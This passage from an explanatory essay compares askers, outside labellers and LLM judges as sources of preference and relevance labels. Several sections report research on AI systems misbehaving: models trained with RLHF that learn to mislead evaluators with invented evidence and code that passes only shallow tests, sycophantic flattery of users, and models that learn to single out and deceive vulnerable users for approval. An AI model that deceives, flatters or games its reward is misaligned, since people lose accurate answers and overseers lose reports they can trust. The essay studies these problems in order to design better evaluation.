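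Human outsiders may be less prone to this mistake. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators used a list of relevant facts about the user to compare personalised and generic answers, and found only a marginal benefit from personalisation. The users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reached a similar verdict, but the two studies used different models and prompts, and neither had human outsiders and askers judge the same answers.

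### Giving outside labellers the missing context

If outsiders disagree with askers because prompts leave too much out, adding the missing details should reduce the disagreement. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to test language models. They classified 76 per cent as open-ended, 19 per cent as subjective and 18 per cent as incomplete, with some prompts in more than one group. Only 2 per cent were ambiguous, as "dog day afternoon meaning" is. Most of the uncertainty was about what kind of answer the person wanted.

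Language models wrote follow-up questions with plausible answers. A follow-up to "Is coffee good for you?", for example, might establish that the user has high blood pressure. Human judges and LLM labellers then compared pairs of answers with or without these details.

When only the judges received the details, agreement rose by 3 to 5 percentage points among human judges, which was not statistically significant, and by 8 to 11 among LLM labellers. The winner also changed in all three pairs of models when LLMs judged, though one pair had been almost tied, and in none of the three when people judged. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that LLM labellers check more systematically whether an answer meets each stated condition.

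The human judges' verdict did change for two of the pairs when the models answering the prompt also received the details. But the models then gave different answers, so the change can't be attributed to the judges being better informed.

The added details were invented, like the narratives that language models write for search queries, so the higher agreement doesn't mean the judges came closer to what the original askers wanted. Putting the same follow-up question to the real asker would avoid this problem and take only a few seconds.

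### From feelings to the quality of an answer

The large gaps in the emotion studies shouldn't be applied directly to preference labels. An outsider can find out what someone felt when writing a post only by asking them, but the quality of an answer depends only partly on things the asker alone knows. An outsider can look up the release date of *Dog Day Afternoon* as easily as the asker can, but has to guess whether the asker wanted the film or the phrase, and whether a long answer would annoy them.

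The results broadly follow this division. Outside labellers' kappa with the writer or user was at most 0.45 for emotions in posts and roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for chatbot users' feelings and motives. It was higher for the two experts who judged coding answers, at 0.61 and 0.72. These kappas come from different tasks and mixes of items, so only their rough order is informative. Outside labels are probably a good substitute for askers' labels on code and factual questions, but a poor one on personal advice, conversation and style.

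### An ownership experiment for chatbot answers

Nobody appears to have published a large experiment in which askers and human outsiders choose between the same chatbot answers, as Google's assessors did with search results. The Arena checks come closest for pairs of answers, but they involved only a few experts, who didn't have to judge on the asker's behalf. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had real users judge answers to their own past prompts, but all the outsiders were machines.

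A good experiment would recruit people before they had a question, to capture prompts as they arose in ordinary use. Each person would write a sentence about what they needed, then immediately choose between two answers. A few days later they would judge some of the same pairs again, to measure how often askers disagree with themselves. Everyone would also judge answers to strangers' prompts, as in Google's experiments, to rule out a difference in skill.

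The outsiders would see the prompt alone, the prompt with the earlier conversation, or both with the asker's sentence. If the sentence closed most of the gap, developers could collect such sentences and keep using contractors. The experiment would also need to limit answer length. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators who judged coding answers on behalf of an imaginary user found the work exhausting, and several skimmed the longest answers.

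Some pairs should have a known better answer, so that the experiment doesn't treat the asker as always right. The researchers could insert a factual error into one answer, or write it so that it fails a condition in the prompt. These pairs would test the judges' care and knowledge more than their understanding of the asker's private needs, so the experiment should also record what happened afterwards, such as whether the code ran or whether the asker had to ask again.

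Suppose askers pick the better answer 75 per cent of the time and outsiders 70 per cent. With one asker and one outsider per prompt, and independent errors, the experiment would need about 1,250 prompts with a known better answer to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If outsiders were right 73 per cent of the time, it would need about 7,500. It would need more prompts if each person contributed many similar ones, and several times as many to compare coding, factual questions and personal advice separately.

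## When the asker is the worse judge

Sakai and colleagues included "cat lily poisonous" among the web queries they wrote for their test collection. Someone who types this knows whether they have a cat and how much detail they want, but presumably doesn't know whether lilies are poisonous to cats. A stranger with a veterinary handbook could better judge whether an answer is right about that.

The best judge therefore depends on which aspect of the answer is being judged. The asker is best placed to say whether it fits their need, but anyone with the knowledge, tools and time can check whether it is correct. If the answer affects other people, as advice about a family quarrel does, the asker has a stake in the verdict and an outside labeller has heard only one side. Neither can tell at the time of judging whether the advice will leave the asker better off a year later.

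Even on fit, where askers have the clearest advantage, they make mistakes.

### Askers who disagree with themselves

Resnick and Savage (1964), in *The consistency of human judgments of relevance*, tested whether people judge documents the same way twice. According to Saracevic, they asked 46 technical professionals which of 34 reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their own interests, then repeated the experiment a month later. Some people read the full text, while others saw only a shorter description, such as a citation or an abstract. Saracevic puts people's agreement with their earlier judgements at 54 per cent for full texts and 70 per cent for citations.

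Resnick and Savage concluded that people can make these judgements consistently, which is hard to reconcile with 54 per cent. One possible explanation is that the percentages are overlaps, which ignore documents that a person rejected both times. Someone who accepts ten of the 34 documents each time, with seven in common, has an overlap of 7/13, or 54 per cent, but has given the same label to 28 of the 34, or 82 per cent. People's interests can also change in a month, so a changed label isn't necessarily a mistake.

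Near-identical documents provide a better test, because an assessor often judges both copies while working through the same pool. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, searched eight years of TREC judgements for such pairs. Many were news stories an agency had sent out twice, or pages from mirrored websites. Among pairs with at least one copy marked relevant, assessors labelled the two copies differently 15 to 19 per cent of the time.

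Assessors gave the two copies of a duplicated document different labels in 16 per cent of pairs at TREC-6 and 19 per cent at TREC-7 and TREC-8 combined, where they were judging topics they had written. NIST tells assessors to ignore repetition, so both copies should get the same label. If the assessor's standard stayed the same, one label in each mismatched pair is wrong. At least 8 or 9 per cent of the labels on these documents would then be wrong, and more if assessors sometimes made the same mistake twice.

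The assessors' overlap with themselves was 0.81 to 0.84, while Voorhees found an overlap of only 0.42 to 0.49 between the people who wrote the TREC-4 topics and other assessors. The documents were different, so the comparison is loose, but most of the disagreement between askers and outsiders doesn't seem to come from askers contradicting themselves.

Assessors were more likely to contradict themselves when more time had passed between judging two copies of a document. At TREC-6, they had judged an average of 133 other documents between the copies when the labels differed, and 32 when the labels matched. Similar documents in between seemed to remind them of their earlier decision. In one large web collection, assessors were also more likely to accept a document if they had just accepted the one before it, even when they had earlier rejected a near-identical copy.

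Outside labellers can do better than askers on this test. Scholer and colleagues also examined the University of Waterloo group's labels for the TREC-6 topics. The group contradicted itself on 8 per cent of pairs, half the rate of the NIST assessors who had written the topics. The Waterloo judges worked from ranked search results, which probably put similar documents close together, while NIST's assessors read the pool in order of document number. Reading order may therefore explain the difference better than any personal quality of the judges.

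### Relevant documents that askers rejected

Consistency tests can't show which of two labels is right. Sakai and colleagues came closer to showing this by re-examining documents they had rejected as askers. The seven authors had written 50 topics about things they wanted to know and judged the results. Two outside labellers had also judged each document, one a student at Waseda University in Tokyo and the other a professional working for a Chinese company.

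The topic authors reread 218 documents that they had rejected but both outsiders had accepted, at least one of them as highly relevant. They changed their minds about 102 of the documents, or 46.8 per cent, and now considered 34 of these highly relevant. They had missed at least one relevant document on 20 of the 23 topics involved. In many of their notes on the highly relevant documents, they wrote, in effect, that they didn't know how they had missed them.

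The 46.8 per cent overstates how often the askers wrongly rejected documents, because they reread only the rejections most likely to be wrong. On the 25 topics in this part of the study, they had originally accepted 1,592 documents and rejected 3,537. The 102 rejections they reversed were about 3 per cent of all their rejections and 6 per cent of the relevant documents then known. The true share of missed documents may be higher, since the askers did not reread another 221 that both outsiders had called relevant but not highly relevant.

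The authors may also have been too generous in changing their minds about some documents. They knew that both outsiders had accepted every document on the list, which may have made them look for reasons to agree. They also had fewer than ten documents per topic to judge, compared with about 207 the first time, so they could pay more attention to each. They still rejected the other 116 documents, and both outsiders were apparently wrong about those.

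The experiment tested only the askers' rejections, but askers may also accept too much. In a 2002 study by Sormunen that Saracevic summarises, nine master's students rejected 25 per cent of the documents that TREC assessors had called relevant and rated another 36 per cent only marginally relevant. This is probably due more to TREC's low threshold for relevance, which a single usable fact meets, than to mistakes by its assessors.

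A software bug could have undermined the result. The organisers had given some judges the documents in random order and others the most promising ones first. As Sakai, Tao and colleagues (2022) explain in *Corrected Evaluation Results*, the program confused the two kinds of list and attached all the labels from the random lists to the wrong documents. The bug did not affect the 46.8 per cent figure, because the 218 documents came from the lists that began with the most promising documents, and the researchers did the study after fixing the bug. The bug had affected two earlier evaluations before the authors noticed it while acting as askers and examining their disagreements with the outsiders.

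Sakai and colleagues conclude that the motivation and training of outside labellers may matter more than whether the judge is the asker. When they ranked systems by nDCG, the ranking from the professional labellers' judgements was closer to the askers' ranking (Kendall's tau of 0.74) than the ranking from the students' judgements was (0.49). They also split the topics in half and ranked the systems on each half. The two rankings agreed with each other more when they were based on the professionals' labels (a mean tau of 0.49) than on the askers' (0.42). These askers' labels were therefore not the most reliable in every respect, though a stable ranking can still be wrong and there were only 18 systems.

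### Convincing answers that are wrong

An asker who rejects a relevant web page has usually overlooked something they could have recognised, but an asker judging a chatbot's answer may be unable to recognise its mistakes. The person asking about lilies can tell that an answer is clear and confident, but may have little else to judge it by. If developers train a model on such people's approval, it could learn to give convincing answers rather than correct ones.

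Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, where nobody tries to make the model deceptive. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers already had the correct answers to the questions and a full set of tests for the programs.

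They trained the question-answering model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on judgements from people who evaluated answers and arguments without a time limit, and the other on Chatbot Arena visitors' votes on answers to their own prompts. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

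Hired evaluators then judged work the models had produced before and after training. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table gives the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

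| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluators without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models became hardly any more accurate. After training, the question-answering models were better at inventing evidence, such as statistics that weren't in the passage, and their arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's tests but passed 58 per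 cent of the full set.

The time limit probably made the evaluators easier to fool. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read in three minutes. Real users often spend less time than that checking an answer, but some can spend much longer, and a programmer will eventually find out if the code fails. The models were also small by current standards. The experiment is still good evidence that approval can rise without accuracy, and that a developer who measured only approval would have thought the models had improved.

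### A preference for agreement

Askers may also favour an answer because it takes their side. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, in five AI assistants. They also found, in existing preference labels, that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained on their preferences sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

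In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how sycophantic AI affects people who ask it for advice. In one experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Half got a version that took their side about as readily as commercial chatbots do, and the other half got one that did not.

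Participants who had talked to the flattering version of the chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent higher on being in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in an earlier version of the paper that these participants also rated the quality of its responses 9 per cent higher, or about half a point on a seven-point scale.

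The flattering chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. If the asker is the only judge, nobody represents the other person. An asker who has heard nothing about the other side may sincerely consider the advice excellent.

The experiment shows that agreement raises an asker's opinion of an answer, which is a problem whenever the asker is wrong. The ratings don't prove that these askers chose the worse advice, because nobody established who had been in the right in each conflict. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the conversation, so the experiment can't show whether anyone apologised or whether the relationship recovered.

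Half a point sounds small, but as with the film and phrase answers, training with a weak penalty can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that askers choose a flattering answer over a frank one 55 per cent of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the flattering answer gets a reward lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the best policy under the usual training penalty has the odds

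$$\frac{P(\text{flattering})}{P(\text{frank})} = e^{0.20/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model.

| Penalty $\beta$ | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

In real preference data, people seem to favour flattery less consistently than this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets, including Chatbot Arena's votes and Anthropic's early comparisons, using a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers validated the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often appeared where agreement was appropriate. A reward model trained on this data might partly learn to agree with users who are right. The risk is greatest on the kinds of prompt where askers prefer agreement even when they are wrong,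 and an average over the whole dataset can hide those prompts.

### Training on users' approval

Developers can also train a model directly on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up. Williams and Carroll (2024) tried this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them to get positive feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

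A developer could easily miss this. If 2 per cent of conversations involve a vulnerable user, a random sample of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of containing none. Average satisfaction wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the other 98 per cent of users would get ordinary answers and the manipulated users would give good ratings. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward manipulation. It does suggest that a few unreliable askers can cause harm that the careful majority's labels don't correct.

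On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to reverse it three days later because the model flattered users. In May, the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI said the update had done well in its standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong. The testers had noticed something that the users' ratings did not reveal. Because the update changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

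### Whether outside labellers are any better

One argument for keeping the asker as judge is that outside labellers have the same faults. They also like confident prose and may prefer an answer that sounds agreeable, and they have less reason to care whether it is true. If they also understand the request less well, their labels would be worse than the asker's.

The experiments support much of this reply. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators who accepted wrong answers were all outsiders paid to be accurate. Training on the votes of Chatbot Arena's askers raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted by nearly as much as training on outsiders' evaluations did (23.5 percentage points compared with 24.1).

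Flattery also swayed outsiders. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, then read a single reply that either took their side or did not. Cheng and colleagues report that these participants also rated the flattering reply's quality 9 per cent higher. It raised their sense of being in the right by 62 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for people discussing their own conflicts, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to show that outsiders are easier to sway.

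The forum's readers had reached a different verdict. They had voted that the poster was in the wrong, which was why the researchers chose these disputes. The readers had judged the poster's conduct, while the participants had judged the reply as if they were the poster. Chouldechova and Mease told their search assessors to judge as the asker would, which is a sensible way to find out what a query meant. It may be a poor choice for personal advice, because the labeller adopts the asker's bias along with the asker's point of view.

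Forum readers are imperfect judges because they hear only the poster's version, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the human responses they used as a baseline probably reflect American norms. But the readers had no stake in the outcome. Across 2,000 posts where readers had condemned the poster, the 11 language models in the study took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time. Using a language model as the judge therefore wouldn't remove the bias by itself.

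Outsiders have an advantage when they can check the facts, as the experts who rejudged Chatbot Arena votes for Chiang and colleagues did. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct, instead of on people's opinions of them. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. A labeller who has the right answer, a working test or time to read the source seems more useful than one who is merely an outsider.

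### Which judgements to ask of whom

A single preference label mixes all these parts of quality together. If an asker picks the answer that says their cat will be fine, the developer can't tell whether they found it clearer, believed it or were relieved by it. Separate questions would let the developer put each one to somebody who can answer it:

| Question about the answer | Who should judge | What they need |
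|---|---|---|
| Is this what the asker meant? | The asker | To judge soon after asking, with some answers repeated to check for slips |
| Are the length and level right? | The asker | Two or more correct answers to compare |
| Is it true, or does the code work? | Anyone who can check | Sources, tests, enough time and pay for accuracy |
| Is it fair to other people? | Several people with no stake in the matter, and those affected where possible | A question about the conduct, not about what the asker would like |
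| Did it help in the end? | The asker, weeks or months later | A record of what happened, as well as the asker's opinion |

The last row is the hardest to fill. Askers may forget the advice, and those it harmed most may be the least likely to reply. Askers may also still believe that flattering advice was good for them. Records can help establish whether a program is still running or a patient saw a doctor, but it's much harder to know whether a friendship would have survived different advice.

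Averaging the ratings on these questions would let an appealing answer score well despite a false claim. It would be safer if people who can check the facts removed the false answers first and the asker then chose among the rest. The checkers should judge only whether the claims are true, because an answer that looks useless to them may be what the asker wanted. A vet can rule out the answer that calls lilies harmless, and the cat's owner can then say which of the remaining answers made it clear what to do.

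## Using a few askers' labels to choose and correct many outside labels

A developer may need judgements on thousands of prompts whose writers it can't reach, but even a few hundred askers can help improve the outside labels. They can write down what they want, so that outsiders judge by those instructions. The developer can also use askers' labels to choose the outsiders who agree with them most, or to measure the error in the outsiders' average and subtract it.

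### Writing down the intent first

An asker can write a sentence about their need and a short rubric, and outsiders can then judge the answers by it. For "dog day afternoon meaning", the result might be:

| Part | What the asker wrote |
|---|---|
| Need | I have just seen the film and want to know why it has that title |
| Essential | Explains "dog days" and connects the phrase with the film |
| Preferred | No more than 100 words |
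| Unwanted | A summary of the plot |

An outsider who has never heard the phrase could use this to reject an accurate plot summary, or a good definition of "dog days" that leaves out the film.

The asker should write the rubric before reading any answers, or they may choose criteria that justify the answer they liked. But people looking into something unfamiliar often can't describe what they need until they have seen some results. If an asker thinks of a new criterion later, the developer can record it separately and have outsiders apply it to every answer, including those they have already judged.

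In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller and colleagues tested how much the asker's own words help. They used Robust04, a TREC collection whose assessors judged topics they had written. An open language model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled 3,000 documents on a three-point scale, following different versions of the topic:

| Who wrote the description and narrative | Kappa with the assessors' labels |
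|---|---|
| The assessor | 0.56 |
| A model that saw only the query | 0.31 |
| A model that saw the query, one relevant document and one irrelevant one | 0.42 |
| A model that saw the query and three documents of each kind | 0.44 |

One relevant document and one irrelevant one closed almost half of the gap between the invented narrative and the assessor's own, and further examples added little. An asker who doesn't want to write criteria could therefore mark one good answer and one bad one, then check a rubric that a model drafts from them.

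Thomas and colleagues found a smaller benefit on the same collection, where adding the narrative to the prompt raised GPT-4's kappa by 0.06 on average. They compared the narrative with no narrative, whereas Keller and colleagues compared it with an invented one, which can lead the labeller to the wrong meaning. Thomas and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4 may have had enough information about these old, public topics to judge relevance without a narrative. A narrative might help more with private or unusual prompts.

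### Choosing labellers by their agreement with askers

A developer can choose labellers by having each candidate judge items that askers have already judged, then keeping the candidates who agree most with the askers. The candidates can be people, language models, or different prompts for the same model. Comparing them with askers can reveal a bias that all the outside labellers share, which comparing them only with each other can't. Thomas and colleagues give the example of people who type a query only to reach a particular website. Labellers who don't realise this won't rate the search results highly for including that site.

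The test needs enough items to tell the candidates apart. Suppose one labeller agrees with askers 80 per cent of the time and another 76 per cent, and the two give different yes-or-no labels to a fifth of the items. A test on 100 items would rank the worse labeller higher about 18 per cent of the time, and a test on 400 items would do so about 4 per cent of the time.

Thomas and colleagues used the assessors' labels for Robust04 to choose a prompt for an in-house version of GPT-4. They tested all 32 combinations of five optional prompt features, and kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Having the model rate a page's topicality and trustworthiness before its overall relevance raised kappa by an average of 0.21. Telling the model that it was a search quality rater lowered kappa by 0.04, and having it simulate five judges lowered it by 0.13.

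Thomas and colleagues then wrote 42 paraphrases of the best prompt. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, although the paraphrases all described the same task and nothing in their wording showed which would do well. A developer who wrote one sensible prompt and never checked it against askers' labels could have got a kappa anywhere in that range. For comparison, the researchers calculated a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained human assessors in an earlier study.

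The best of 42 paraphrases may have scored highest partly by luck. To test this, Thomas and colleagues split the labels in half at random 1,000 times and each time picked the best paraphrase on one half. In 989 of the splits, that paraphrase also beat the original prompt on the other half.

The sample makes the model's labels look more dependable than they would be in ordinary use, because it had equal numbers of highly relevant, relevant and irrelevant documents. With the best of the 32 prompts, the assessor had also accepted 94 per cent of the documents the model accepted. But the model accepted about one in ten irrelevant documents, and 94 per cent of all the labels in Robust04 are for irrelevant documents. At the same error rates, only about a third of the documents it accepted from the full set would be relevant. Ranking 110 search systems with the model's labels still gave a fairly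 similar order to ranking them with the assessors' labels, with a tau of 0.77 to 0.86 depending on the measure.

### Bing's labels from real searchers

Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft also describe how the company chose labellers for its search engine, Bing. Microsoft had used language models for most of Bing's offline evaluation since late 2022, alongside expert human labellers. It checked them against gold labels that came mostly from employees and contractors during their normal searches, and partly from public feedback.

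These searchers judged results at or near the time they needed them, with the full results page in view. Each record contained the query, a description of the need, details such as the place and date, and at least two results that the searcher had marked good, neutral or bad. Microsoft turned these marks into about 2.5 million pairs, each with a better and a worse result, from about 50 countries and in about ten languages. A labeller was accurate on a pair if it gave the better result the higher score.

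| Labeller | Accuracy | Labels in a given time | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 1/15 | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 1/100 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 10 | 1/20 |

The last two columns are also relative to typical crowd workers. GPT-4 agreed with searchers slightly more often than Microsoft's own staff did, at 1/160 of the cost. Thomas and colleagues also report that retraining parts of Bing's ranking system on the model's labels produced about six months of normal improvement in one step.

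This is better evidence for LLM labellers than most, because the searchers themselves supplied the standard, but it doesn't show how often GPT-4 was right. If the percentages are relative increases, typical crowd workers matched searchers on at most 78 per cent of pairs, since a rate 28 per cent higher would be about 100 per cent. The gold records also included descriptions of what the searchers needed. Thomas and colleagues expect the model's labels to be less accurate for queries taken straight from a search log, which lack these descriptions.

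Searchers can fall for a misleading caption or an unreliable page, so Microsoft staff reviewed the queries and results in the gold set. Trained assessors also relabelled a sample of the model's recent work every week. Large changes in the rate of disagreement were rare, and when the company investigated them, it sided with the model about as often as with the assessors.

### Objections to language models as judges

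Thomas and colleagues were partly answering *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), in which Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues warned against fully automatic labelling. Their main concern was that "LLMs are not people". A model can imitate how people write about documents without its labels reflecting what a person would find useful. They also worried that evaluation would become circular if search systems used the same models as the labellers.

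Soboroff applies his point about answer keys to language models, arguing that a new search system may score worse against an older model's labels because it is better than that model. Human labels also limit what an evaluation can measure, but he considers human performance the right ideal for a search system.

His 2001 experiment shows how this can affect the best systems. He labelled random documents from TREC pools as relevant, and the best systems then scored about as badly as the worst. Aslam and Savell later explained why. At TREC-8, an average of 11 systems had retrieved each relevant document and three had retrieved each irrelevant one, but the pool included each document only once. Random labels therefore rewarded systems for finding what the others had found. An LLM labeller chooses much better than chance, but if it tends to favour the same documents as ordinary search systems,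 it could underrate an unusually good one in the same way.

*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, by Clarke and Dietz, responds to a claim by Upadhyay and colleagues that LLM labels could replace fully manual ones in TREC-style evaluations. The claim was based on a 2024 TREC evaluation that used UMBRELA, an open labelling tool modelled on Bing's approach. Kendall's tau between the system rankings from UMBRELA's labels and those from human labels was 0.89 over all 75 systems. Among the 20 best systems it was only 0.51, which means the two rankings put about a quarter of the pairs of systems in opposite orders.

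One research team deliberately tried to exploit automatic scoring by entering a system that used language models' judgements to order its results. The system ranked fifth on UMBRELA's labels and 28th on human labels. When Clarke and Dietz simulated every system using UMBRELA to reorder its results, tau among the top five systems fell to −0.40, so seven of the ten pairs were in opposite orders.

The tau of 0.51 is weaker evidence against LLM labellers than it seems. People had judged only 27 of the queries, and the best systems had similar scores. Another human judge could easily reverse gaps of less than about 0.03, by the averaging argument with an $s$ of 0.10. Clarke and Dietz don't report how well two human judges would have agreed about the same 20 systems. The simulation is more convincing, because UMBRELA also scored the reordered systems much higher than people did.

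### Replies and newer results

Bing's labels from searchers partly answer the objection that models aren't people, because Microsoft could use them to check whether GPT-4 understood what searchers wanted. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that search systems could begin to fit a model's quirks, but GPT-4's labels were still closer to the searchers' own than those of outside human labellers.

Faggioli and colleagues gave two possible replies to the charge of circularity. The labelling model might need too much compute to run as a search engine, or it might have information that the search systems lack. The first reply is weak if a system can use such a model to reorder only its top few results. Soboroff accepts a version of the second. A model trained on human labels for the test topics can measure systems that weren't given those labels. A rubric from the asker should help for the same reason,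 as long as the systems under test don't get it too.

Cost and access are now much smaller obstacles. Keller and colleagues repeated Thomas and colleagues' test with open models, which anyone can download. All but two of the models matched or beat the original kappa of 0.64, and the best reached 0.80. However, the TREC labels have been public for years and may have been in the models' training data, so new labels from askers would be a fairer test.

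Newer studies have also found consistent errors in models' labels. On TREC's 2019 Deep Learning collection, Keller and colleagues' models accepted 71 per cent of the passages when given only the query and 60 per cent when also given a model-written narrative, while human assessors accepted 44 per cent. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) also reports overrating across several open models, though less with yes-or-no labels than with grades. A passage's length affected the models' labels even when its meaning stayed the same, as did repeating the query's words.

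According to *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), LLM labellers often agree with each other more than with people, and their biases are structured rather than random. A vote among several models would therefore leave much of the error in place. How this error affects system rankings also depends on the measure. *NormasTCU* recommends LLM labels for comparing systems by nDCG over the top ten results, but not by precision or recall at the same depth.

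Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tested how far judges give higher scores to systems like themselves. They used each of eight re-rankers (models that reorder search results), drawn from three families, to judge all eight. Every judge tended to give the highest scores to itself and its own family. For example, each of two versions of RankLLaMA, one smaller and one larger, ranked itself first and the other second.

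Some judges from Rank1, a family of models that write out their reasoning, agreed with TREC's assessors about as well as UMBRELA did, but were still biased towards their own family. Choosing the labeller with the highest kappa is therefore not enough. The developer should also compare the labeller's labels with askers' labels separately for each system under test, which will show whether the labeller overrates one of them.

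Human labels weren't a perfect standard in this experiment either. Between 12 and 29 per cent of the Rank1 systems' top ten results had no human label and so counted as irrelevant. These missing labels may explain some of the gap between Rank1's rating of its own results and the rating based on human labels. They can't easily explain why each version of RankLLaMA rated its own results above the other's.

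### Correcting the average

Even the best available outside labellers will have some bias. A developer who just wants to know which of two models askers prefer needs to know only how far off the average label is, and doesn't have to correct every label.

Suppose that outsiders cast 10,000 votes between models A and B, and choose A 58 per cent of the time. The developer also has askers and outsiders judge the same 400 items, which it has picked at random from the same stream of prompts:

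| | Outsider chose A | Outsider chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asker chose A | 194 | 22 | 216 |
| Asker chose B | 38 | 146 | 184 |
| Total | 232 | 168 | 400 |

Outsiders chose A on 232 of these items (58 per cent) and askers chose it on 216 (54 per cent), a difference of four percentage points. Subtracting this difference from the outsiders' 58 per cent in the large sample gives an estimate of 54 per cent for askers.

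Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. They developed it for combining a few measurements with many machine predictions, but the "predictions" can just as well be human outsiders' votes. The estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{f}_N + (\bar{y}_n - \bar{f}_n)$$

where $\bar{f}_N$ is the outsiders' average on the large sample of $N$ items, and $\bar{y}_n$ and $\bar{f}_n$ are the askers' and outsiders' averages on the $n$ shared items. On average, the estimate equals what askers would have chosen, however biased the outsiders are. If they favour A by 20 points, they will tend to do so in both samples, and the bias cancels out.

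The correction does add uncertainty, because 400 items give only a rough measure of the gap. As Chen, Guo and Li (2026) explain in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, the variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the outsiders' votes, which is 0.58 × 0.42, or 0.2436. $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the difference between the asker's vote and the outsider's on each shared item, where the difference (asker minus outsider) is 1, 0 or −1. The two disagree on 60 of the 400 items (15 per cent) and the mean difference is −0.04, so $\sigma_d^2$ is 0.15 − 0.04², or 0.1484. The standard error is the square root of 0.2436/10,000 + 0.1484/400, or 2.0 percentage points. Using only the 400 askers' votes would give a standard error of 2.5 points.

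| Labels used | Estimate for A | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 outsiders, uncorrected | 58% | 57.0% to 59.0% |
| 400 askers alone | 54% | 49.1% to 58.9% |
| Both, with the correction | 54% | 50.1% to 57.9% |

The uncorrected interval is very narrow and does not contain 54 per cent. The askers' labels alone do not rule out that B is better, but the corrected estimate narrowly does.

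If outsiders and askers disagreed on 30 per cent of items, with the same average gap of four points, the standard error of the corrected estimate would be 2.8 points. The developer would then do better to ignore the 10,000 outside votes and use only the 400 askers' labels. In this example, the simple correction gives a less precise estimate than the askers' labels alone once disagreement passes about 24 per cent, because the individual differences then add more noise than the large sample removes.

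### Giving the outside labels less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by choosing how much weight to give the outside labels. Their estimate for an average is

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y}_n + \lambda(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n)$$

A weight $\lambda$ of 0 leaves out the outsiders' labels in the large sample, while a weight of 1 gives the simple correction. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate free of the outsiders' bias, because the two outsider averages differ only by chance.

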